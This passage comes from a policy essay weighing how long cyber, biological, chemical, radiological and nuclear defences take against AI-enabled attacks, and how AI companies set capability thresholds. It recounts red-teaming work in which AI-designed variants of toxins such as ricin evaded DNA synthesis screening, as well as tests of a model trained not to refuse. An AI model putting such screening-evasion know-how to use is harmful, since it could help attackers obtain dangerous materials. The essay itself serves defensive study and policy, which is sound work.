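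Much essential equipment belongs to organisations of the second kind. Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage most critical infrastructure in the United States, and that smaller organisations cannot afford large teams of defenders. On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security services, but the warning is consistent with the patching figures. A hospital that takes three months to install a fix can do little with a few months' notice unless it also gets more staff.

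Small organisations can partly avoid the problem by letting someone else run their software. A shop that keeps its website with a large host may have received the PHP patch without doing anything. This works well for websites and email, but not for equipment such as water pumps, which has to stay on site.

The makers of widely used software can be short of staff too. PHP is free, and Whittaker says it is getting more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. Large technology companies benefit from the language without paying their share of its upkeep. Funding maintainers would therefore shorten the wait for fixes at thousands of companies, although each company would still have to install them.

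### Equipment that is hard to patch

Industrial control systems run physical processes such as pumping water or generating power. Operators leave them unpatched for years, and one of the main reasons Hendrycks and colleagues gave is that the process is difficult to stop. A faulty patch can also do more harm than it would on an office computer, because crashing a controller can stop a town's water supply. Operators therefore want to test patches on matching equipment first, but a small utility may not own a spare set.

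Flaws in medical devices are also slow to repair. A scanner or an infusion pump may have a common flaw in ordinary software, but the hospital usually cannot change that software itself. It has to wait for the manufacturer to adapt and test the fix, and then find a time to install it when no patient needs the machine. If the manufacturer no longer supports the device, the hospital has to isolate it from the network or replace it.

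Abandoned software has no one left to patch it. The October fixes covered four versions of PHP, 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers ran outdated ones. Their owners had to move to a newer version, which could break the website, unless a supplier had adapted the fix for the old one. PHP is also built into old routers and storage boxes, some of them 12 years old, whose owners may not know it is there. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria considered these devices a low priority as long as untrusted networks could not reach them.

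A flaw in the design of a computer chip is even harder to repair, because no update can alter the circuits. Software can sometimes avoid the faulty part, though this often slows the computer. Otherwise the owner has to replace the chip, much as the owners of buildings with the master-key weakness had to replace their locks.

Isolation is often the best quick defence for such equipment. In October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet in France had fallen by 71% after a cyberattack. Owners can evidently disconnect many machines faster than they could replace them, but these owners did so after an attack, as Murphy and Stone would expect. An isolated machine also keeps its flaw, so an attacker who gets into the network by another route, such as an engineer's laptop, can still use it.

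### Cryptography

Cryptography is the hardest case, because the fault can lie in the mathematics. Banks, browsers and phones rely on methods whose security depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a quick solution, even a program without mistakes becomes vulnerable, and its makers have to replace the method.

One such replacement was already under way, because a large quantum computer could break the most common methods for exchanging keys and signing messages. The US standards agency, NIST, had approved some "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics and was considering others, including HAWK, a method for digital signatures. These signatures show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves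 HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the result did not affect any system in use.

Halving the strength cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work. If a method had 128 bits of strength, for example, losing half would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model needed about 60 hours and around $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack.

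HAWK's designers withdrew it within a day, on 29 July, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), and nothing had to be replaced because nobody had deployed it. The attack was also easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic also found a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but Green considers claims like that much harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts may still have to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

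Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is still moving to new methods. His exception was the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography depends on. The HAWK case supports the optimistic view, because the weakness was found while it was still easy to change course.

Replacing a method already in use is much slower. A bank cannot rely on a new one until its customers' phones and browsers support it too, and may have to keep the old one running for those that don't. It also has to find every place where its own systems use the old method, including in equipment whose suppliers may have closed.

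Replacing an encryption method does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already copied. The eavesdropper can store them and read them years later if someone breaks the old method, and medical records and state secrets may still be sensitive by then. Digital signatures are less exposed, because a bank that stops accepting the old kind also stops most new forgeries.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both nevertheless brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Both are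 wealthy companies with expert staff, and they knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else. Since they expect to need months even when hurrying, a hospital or a local bank will probably need years.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging the danger. The companies named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US government notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Both can be true if the weaknesses are serious but nobody can yet exploit them easily. This reading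 fits the report by VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the laboratories had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The government and researchers disagree about whether this work should continue. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. It is unclear whether all of them complied. The request has a sound basis because repair is slow, and a stolen attack would stay useful until people stopped using the old methods. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

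The companies make the related point that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but only defenders who know about the danger can use that time. The companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer, but the public warning came in December, so everyone else lost several months of preparation. However, an earlier warning might have sent rivals looking for the same weaknesses. Announcing the need to switch without publishing the attack is a reasonable compromise, but it works here only because a replacement was ready.

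### Which cyber defences are quick

The table sorts cyber defences by what takes the most time. The lead times are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| What needs repair | Slowest part of the work | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers, cloud services and websites at large hosts | Agreeing on a fix and testing it | Days to about ten weeks |
| Software that each owner has to update | Finding affected systems and installing the patch | Weeks to several months after release |
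| Industrial and medical equipment | Waiting for the supplier and for a safe time to stop the machine | Months to years |
| Abandoned software and faulty chips | Buying and installing replacements | Years, and some owners never do it |
| Cryptography already in use | Changing every system that has to communicate | Under a year for Anthropic and OpenAI, probably years for most others |

The common claim that software companies can repair flaws in days or weeks fits the first row well, but it fits the second only if "repair" means releasing a patch. In the third and fourth rows, repair resembles building a physical defence, because someone has to pay for equipment, make it, deliver it and install it at thousands of sites. AI can help engineers plan that work, but a hospital still has to take its scanner out of use for an afternoon, and a utility still has to obtain a new controller.

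The research behind NIST's post-quantum cryptography standards is done, but most systems have yet to adopt them, much as a country might have an approved vaccine that most people have not yet received. If AI also broke the new standards, researchers would have to start again, and no one knows how long that would take.

Owners of equipment that is slow to replace have to prepare much earlier. A water company, for example, needs money and a replacement plan years before anyone knows which flaw an attacker will use. It can start without knowing the flaw, because newer equipment that its supplier still updates will help against many flaws.

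## How long defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack take

Paramedics can inject an antidote to nerve gas within minutes, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and longer to reach most people. The claim that physical defences take years therefore needs checking for each kind of weapon. Its accuracy depends on whether the harm spreads by itself, what physical obstacle stops attackers, which defences already exist and what AI can change.

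### Biological weapons

Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Letters containing it killed five people in the United States in 2001, and doctors gave antibiotics to thousands of others who might have breathed it in. Cleaning up took much longer, and one postal centre in Washington stayed closed for over two years. Smallpox does spread between people, but the United States already holds enough vaccine for its whole population. For both diseases, most of the remaining work is getting the antibiotics or vaccine to people.

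A new contagious virus is especially hard to defend against in time. If infections double every five days and nobody changes their behaviour, one case becomes about a million after 20 doublings, or 100 days.

Attackers need skilled people, a laboratory and biological materials. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members and failed. By 2017 two Canadian scientists doing vaccine research could recreate horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. But they were experts, and the worry is that AI will replace some of that expertise.

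Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, thinks that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but that they cannot invent a wholly new virus or replace the supplies needed to make one. Kaelber therefore expects the near-term danger to resemble natural pandemics, and considers the ability to counter known viruses the most important defence.

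Kaelber also doubts that slowing the most advanced AI models would hold back biological threats as well as it would cyberattacks, because the most important biological design tools are not chatbots. If so, a limit on chatbots would keep step-by-step advice from novices but do little about specialised design tools, many of which anyone can download. CSIS found that only a handful of these tools have safeguards, which users can get around.

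### RAND's study of attack and defence in biology

In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked whether biology favours attackers or defenders. Their method was to identify broad differences between the two sides' positions and describe whom each one favours. They found five, of which four favour attackers, as *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) recounts:

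- A pathogen copies itself, while people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions.
- Attackers can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail and try again, while a single failure of defence could lead to a global catastrophe.

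Defenders have more money and better laboratories than attackers, and they can work openly. This is their only advantage, and it may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

The list does not show how large each difference is, so a count of four against one does not show the overall balance. Most of the list also applies to computer security, where attackers need only one flaw, can keep trying and often spend less than defenders, so those points cannot justify treating the two domains differently. The difference in speed is a better reason. Computer worms copy themselves, as pathogens do, but a patch can also be copied almost for free, whereas every dose of vaccine has to be made and given to someone.

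Whether biology favours attackers or defenders also depends on the technology. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, accepts RAND's findings but argues that tools for detecting engineered germs and tracing them to a laboratory clearly favour defenders. These tools offer attackers nothing and may deter some who fear getting caught. Moulange thinks protein design helps both sides about equally, but that attackers then benefit from their other advantages.

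*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* makes a broader objection. The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from nearly 50 years of writing, mainly about conventional and nuclear war. The essay argues that people worried about catastrophe now focus too much on defensive technology and should put more effort into political institutions that work with allies, investigate risks and stop threats. The objection is fair, because the number of attacks depends on who wants to attack and whether anyone catches them first, but it does not change how long vaccines take.

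### Surveillance

Doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID-19 in December 2019 because several patients had unexplained pneumonia. They would have noticed much later if the virus had spread for months before anyone felt ill. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, another RAND study, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) designed a detection system for such a "silent" pathogen.

The system would sequence all the genetic material in aircraft wastewater from ten major international airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers, so that analysts could look for anything unusual rather than for particular germs. Patel and colleagues call for 145 billion short stretches of genetic code a day from the wastewater and 16 million longer ones from the swabs. The system would need so many from the wastewater because a new pathogen would make up a tiny share of the genetic material in it. If one stretch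 in a billion came from the pathogen, the wastewater would yield about 145 of them a day.

The machines for this exist, so most of the lead time goes to finding money, buying equipment and hiring staff. The United States has run a national wastewater monitoring network since 2020 and has tested aircraft wastewater at some airports, though on a much smaller scale. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (July 2026) still called for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics. AI could help analysts pick out unfamiliar genetic sequences, but only in samples that someone has collected.

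### Vaccines

COVID-19 produced the fastest new vaccines in history:

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence came out |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
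| Around the start of 2022 | Half the world's people have completed a first course | About 720 |

The defence lead time for the world as a whole was therefore about two years, rather than 11 months. It was shorter in rich countries, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten people had received a vaccine dose by the end of 2021.

Even this pace depended on earlier research. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and had worked on mRNA, the technology behind both vaccines, for decades. The US government also committed about $18 billion to its Operation Warp Speed programme. A vaccine against a virus from a less familiar family could take longer.

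In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, adopted the goal in a $3.5 billion plan for 2022 to 2026. The idea is to do as much as possible in advance by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping trial networks and factories ready.

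Meeting the 100-day target would have brought the first COVID-19 authorisation forward by 226 days, or about seven and a half months. If manufacture and delivery had taken as long as they did, half the world would still have waited about 16 months. The mission remains a target, but preparation can speed up the response. In early 2025, researchers in Uganda began a vaccine trial against the Sudan type of Ebola four days after the government declared an outbreak, because they already had doses. Making a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus in 100 days would be much harder.

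Decisions by governments and companies can also set progress back, so science does not account for all of the lead time. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then essentially shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

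Designing vaccines faster with AI would do little to reduce delays, since scientists designed Moderna's vaccine in two days. AI may help more with preparation, for example by finding parts of a virus family that rarely change. It could also help companies plan trials and run factories. But volunteers' immune systems would still need weeks to respond, and a trial has to last long enough to show whether the vaccine works.

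Vaccines also show a problem with the formula for exposed time. Defenders cannot start work on a specific vaccine when an AI model gains a dangerous ability, because they do not know which pathogen an attacker will choose until they find it. A longer adaptation buffer would therefore not make that vaccine available sooner. It would help only with work that does not depend on knowing the pathogen, such as prototype vaccines, spare factory capacity, masks and surveillance.

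### Treatments

Treatments can arrive sooner than vaccines if an existing drug works. In June 2020, five months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill COVID-19 patients. The US authorised the first antibody treatment in November, but new variants later made such antibodies ineffective. It did not authorise Paxlovid, a new antiviral pill, until December 2021.

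AI may shorten the search for new drugs. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that researchers have already designed proteins that bind to the viruses behind influenza and COVID-19. Such proteins could help with detection and treatment. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets (Owens 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). But binding is an early step, and any resulting drug would still need safety tests, trials and a manufacturer.

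Defenders also need access to the models. Anthropic withholds these biological capabilities from general users of its most capable model because they could also help someone develop a weapon. Moulange complains that many people who work on pandemic preparedness have received no special access from any major AI company. Staged access to biological models could therefore shorten the lead time for treatments, but would need to start long before an outbreak.

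### Protective equipment and cleaner air

A good mask works against almost any airborne germ, so governments can buy masks before they know which germ is coming. Patel and colleagues looked for physical defences that could keep essential services running until medicines arrive. For a fast-spreading lethal virus, they recommend stockpiling reusable rubber-like respirators for all vital workers. These cover the nose and mouth and also filter exhaled air, which protects other people.

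Stockpiling respirators would be fairly cheap. For illustration, if 50 million workers each needed a respirator and spare filters, at $40 per worker, the equipment would cost $2 billion, a ninth of what the US government committed to Operation Warp Speed. The equipment would also need storage and occasional replacement, and workers would have to learn how to fit it. Factories already make such respirators, so a country could probably build a stockpile within a few years if it ordered now. It would struggle to do so after an outbreak, when other countries would be ordering too.

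For indoor air, Patel and colleagues recommend enough equipment to give all vital workplaces 2.5 "equivalent air changes" an hour. Ventilation, filters or germ-killing light must remove as many germs each hour as replacing the room's air with clean air two and a half times. A room of 200 cubic metres would need 500 cubic metres of clean air an hour. Two portable machines that each clean 250 could provide this, and someone could install them in an afternoon. Rebuilding the ventilation of a whole country's buildings would take decades, and few owners have much reason to start. ASHRAE, the American society of ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but it is voluntary unless local rules adopt it.

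To find out whether the equipment could work at all, Patel and colleagues combine a nearly worst-case pathogen with a nearly best-case response, in which officials act swiftly and most people comply. They conclude that the equipment could plausibly work at a cost a single government could afford, but say their analysis is neither precise nor conclusive. Disputes over masks during COVID-19 suggest that a real response would go worse than the one they assume.

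The third scenario is a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment. People would need sealed suits and shelters that keep germs out by pumping in filtered air. The first recommendation for this scenario is only to build and test prototypes, so nobody can give a reliable lead time.

The common claim that physical defences are slow is therefore too broad. Vaccines are slow because much of the work cannot start until scientists have the pathogen, but respirators and air cleaners are delayed mostly because no one has bought them. An unfilled stockpile is a good reason to start spending but a weaker reason to restrict AI for years.

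### Screening DNA orders

Some biological defences rely partly on software. Many companies that make custom DNA for laboratories check each order before shipping it. Their software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The companies also check who the customer is and whether the stated research makes sense. These checks can stop an attacker from turning a computer design into physical material.

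In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to test whether AI could defeat the software. They used freely available protein design tools to produce altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, including the toxin ricin. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. The team generated about 76,000 designs, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

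The software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the altered toxins and that in some tests the tools caught none of the ricin variants. The team then worked with DNA companies and software makers on a patch. The patch took ten months, compared with ten weeks for PHP's emergency fixes, and went to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

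Ticong reports that average detection rose to 72% after the patches. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives an average of 97%, but only for designs that computer measures rated as more likely to keep working. The 72% apparently covers a wider set. If those measures are right, the 97% is the better guide to safety, because a toxin that no longer works is harmless. The earlier figure of 23% is for a single tool and the 72% is an average of several, so the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement.

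In a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether four patched tools could also recognise short pieces of the altered genes. They divided 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces. Two tools reliably caught pieces as short as 50 DNA letters, the length that US guidance recommended tools handle by October 2026. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

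The follow-up also cites a laboratory study that made redesigned versions of harmless proteins. Its results suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that still work and get past patched software. Together, the two studies are better evidence than the original computer test, but they apply only to the design tools the researchers tried.

The patched software still checks for resemblance to known dangers, but as design tools improve, they may produce working proteins that resemble none of them. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that instead predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues found no such system ready for use, and do not know whether predicting the function of a very short sequence is possible. Companies would probably also need to consider the customer and other orders.

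Patching the screening software does not close every gap, because some DNA suppliers do not screen orders at all. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on the problem full-time. Few attackers seem to have tried so far. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters in 2025 that "close to zero" people had attempted to order malicious proteins, but this is little evidence of what will happen once AI makes the other steps easier.

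Biological risks can need adaptive rules, as cyber risks do, and DNA screening is a strong example. Developers of screening tools find weaknesses by simulating attacks, warn each other privately, issue patches and test again. The US standards agency NIST has run monthly tests of these tools since August 2025. A rule that fixed today's list of dangerous sequences would soon be out of date, because the main US list contains only 63 regulated pathogens and toxins, by CSIS's count. A law could still require every DNA supplier to screen and leave the list open to revision.

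Screening DNA synthesis can also lengthen the adaptation buffer without restricting any AI model, because attackers who have learned what to make would still need the materials. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually weaken it. Screening can therefore give slower defences time to be put in place, but it cannot replace them.

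### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons poison people who come into contact with them. The poison can drift in the air or cling to clothes, but it does not multiply, so an attack cannot grow into a pandemic. Attackers need the right ingredients, and have to make and handle a substance that could easily kill them before they use it. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, after its attempts at biological attacks failed, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed more than a dozen people and sent thousands to hospital.

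Governments try to control the ingredients of chemical weapons, known as precursors, through treaties, export licences and reports of suspicious purchases. This is difficult because many precursors have ordinary industrial uses. The controls already exist, and officials can add a chemical to a list much faster than a company can develop a vaccine. However, it may take years for many countries to agree on the addition.

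Detectors can identify many known agents within seconds or minutes, but only where someone has installed them. A novel chemical might not match anything in their libraries. Doctors have effective antidotes to nerve agents and cyanide, but none to mustard gas, so they can only treat its burns. Because nerve agents act quickly, the United States keeps antidotes in more than 1,000 places across the country. Over 90% of Americans live within an hour of one, but an hour may still be too long for the worst affected.

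People can be decontaminated quickly, but places take much longer. Taking off contaminated clothes removes most of the chemical, and washing removes much of the rest. After Russian agents poisoned a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, British teams took almost a year to clean the city's contaminated sites. The sites stayed closed until then, which limited the danger to the public.

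AI could give attackers some of the specialist chemistry knowledge they lack, but it could also help defenders. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) think AI could improve detection, decision-making and crisis response across all four types of weapon. Their paper proposes a research agenda based on five workshops and does not measure how much AI helps either side.

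The case for an early limit on AI help with chemical weapons is that an attack kills in the first hour, before much emergency help can arrive. Governments that need more antidotes or detectors can usually buy existing products, so a delay of several years would improve chemical defences less than it might improve pandemic defences.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. People can carry contamination on their shoes and clothes, but the total amount never grows. Fear, evacuation and the cost of cleanup could do more harm than the radiation.

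The main obstacle to a radiological attack is obtaining a strong radioactive source, and information does little to overcome it. Someone who has a source can cause serious harm without any expertise, as happened by accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. Scrap collectors there took an unguarded radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was. Four people died, and officials had to check more than 100,000 for contamination.

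The best defence is therefore to guard such sources or get rid of them. A hospital can add locks and alarms within weeks or months. Replacing the source may take years, because the hospital needs another machine that does the same job. American hospitals, for example, have used radioactive caesium to treat blood before transfusions, but X-ray machines can also do this. Congress set a goal of removing the caesium machines by the end of 2027.

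Treatments also exist for some kinds of contamination. Prussian blue, a pigment, helps the body get rid of caesium, and iodine tablets protect the thyroid if people take them in time. Neither protects against all radiation. Cleaning up a city district could take months or years.

AI changes little about radiological defence unless it helps someone find or steal a radioactive source. It might help inspectors analyse readings from radiation detectors, but guarding a source does not depend on how capable the latest model is. Governments should remove badly protected sources quickly whether or not AI companies restrict their models.

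### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear explosion causes most of its harm within seconds, and fallout then spreads with the wind. Shelters and evacuation can save people farther away, but no medicine or equipment can protect a city from the blast.

Most attackers can't build a nuclear bomb because they lack highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium does not work in a bomb, and producing either one takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. According to CSIS, Iraq under Saddam Hussein spent around $10 billion on its nuclear weapons programme and still failed. The United States' biological weapons programme during the Second World War cost about 3% as much as its atomic bomb project.

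Information has been a much weaker barrier to building a nuclear weapon than fissile material. In an American experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no access to secrets produced a credible bomb design from published sources, but they could not have built the bomb without fissile material. A terrorist group that learned the same physics from an AI model today would still need that material. A state with its own uranium plants could gain more from technical help, but it would also have its own scientists.

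Controlling nuclear material can be fast. In 1994 an American team packed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Kazakhstan within weeks and flew it to the United States, though negotiations and preparations had taken over a year. Removing the uranium meant that even someone who knew how to build a bomb could no longer steal it from Kazakhstan. Governments still have to guard the material that remains elsewhere, and inspectors have to keep checking for new production.

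A permanent ban on AI help with nuclear weapons would have to be justified by something other than the time it takes to develop defences. The reasons could be that the harm would be enormous, that few people have a legitimate need for detailed weapons advice, and that even a very small chance of helping someone build a weapon might be too high.

### Whether the lead-time argument covers all four

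The table separates contagious germs from other biological weapons, because their defences differ so much.

| Weapon | Does the harm multiply? | Attackers' main physical obstacle | Time that defences take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious germs | Yes | Biological materials and laboratory work | Ten months to two years or more for a new vaccine; perhaps a few years for a full stockpile of respirators |
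| Other germs and toxins | No | Biological materials and laboratory work | Days to deliver stockpiled drugs, if suitable ones exist; up to years to clean buildings |
| Chemical | No | Ingredients and safe production | Minutes to hours for antidotes; up to a year or more to clean sites |
| Radiological | No | A strong radioactive source | Weeks or months for better security; years to replace sources |
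| Nuclear | No | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | No adequate physical defence; about a year or more to remove material from a willing country |

The argument fits contagious biological weapons best. Their harm can grow faster than factories can produce vaccines, and governments have not yet built many of the general defences that would help in the meantime. Delaying widespread access to dangerous AI capabilities could give governments time to build those defences. In August 2026 Steph Guerra, who led another RAND report, told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous biological thresholds. If she is right, governments still have some time to prepare.

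Another reason for governments to prepare is that defences may deter attacks. Guerra's report treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole strategy on a similar idea. An attacker has less reason to release a germ if the target can contain it. This may not deter someone who wants only to kill a few people, or who does not care whether the attack succeeds. But masks and clean air would also help against natural pandemics, so the money would be well spent even if no attack came.

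The argument that slow defences justify a fixed threshold is weaker for chemical weapons, since most useful defences already exist and can be bought. It mostly fails for radiological and nuclear weapons, because safety depends on controlling materials. A government that wants one fixed threshold for all CBRN risks needs another reason, such as the scale of the possible harm. If slow defences are its only reason, the threshold should cover AI help with contagious pathogens, and separate rules should cover the other weapons.

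## How a fixed threshold works for biological and chemical weapons

AI companies have mostly set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons together, without separating contagious germs from weapons that don't spread. They all follow much the same procedure. A company describes how someone could use a model to cause mass deaths, then tests whether a new model would help that person. If the company decides the model has crossed its threshold, it adds safeguards before release.

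On paper these thresholds are fixed. In practice, companies use judgement at almost every step, beginning with the wording.

### The current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead.

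OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses the same wording and explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the older document is still the foundation of its approach.

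Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has one main threshold for all four types of CBRN weapon. A model reaches this threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind also added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

| Company | Known weapons | New weapons | Baseline for measuring uplift | Radiological and nuclear weapons |
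|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Replaces a world-leading specialist | AI models of 2023, for new weapons | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or does the biological engineering alone | Tools of 2021, for help to novices | Under study, no threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Help that adds severe expected harm | Same threshold | A world without generative AI | Same threshold |

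The fixed baselines are a strength, because they prevent the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

The companies disagree most about radiological and nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for CBRN help to state weapons programmes, but its current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI explains that much of the expertise needed for a nuclear weapon is classified and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Its plan to keep working on the question with national security officials is reasonable.

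Google DeepMind comes closest to using the argument from slow defences. It says that leaking a model with CBRN abilities could be highly damaging because defences against some of these threats are difficult to build. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help. Despite this difference, it recommends the same level of security against theft in both cases, because the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be able to steal the model.

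### From test to release

A system card is a company's report on how it tested a model. The system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 shows each step for one model. Anthropic released that model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to vetted users, with fewer restrictions, as Claude Mythos 5.

For many of the tests, Anthropic used a version of the model that it had trained not to refuse, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do for someone who got around them. Biologists and chemists tried to get dangerous help from this version, and automated tests measured its skill at virology and at designing genetic sequences. In one trial, five teams worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. Each team consisted of a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user.

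The strongest evidence on CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs were each paired with an AI expert for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

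Anthropic concluded that the model might have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading, but with only six pairs, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five even if they and the specialists were equally good. No group worked without AI, so the graders could only estimate the time saved.

However, the model made arithmetic errors in chemistry, was weak at thinking of new approaches, and stated invented figures as confidently as sourced ones. A user could tell which figures were invented only by redoing the calculations.

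Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer then had to decide which thresholds the model had crossed. The company found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, but treated this one as if it did. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models had. It thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially raise the team's chances of success.

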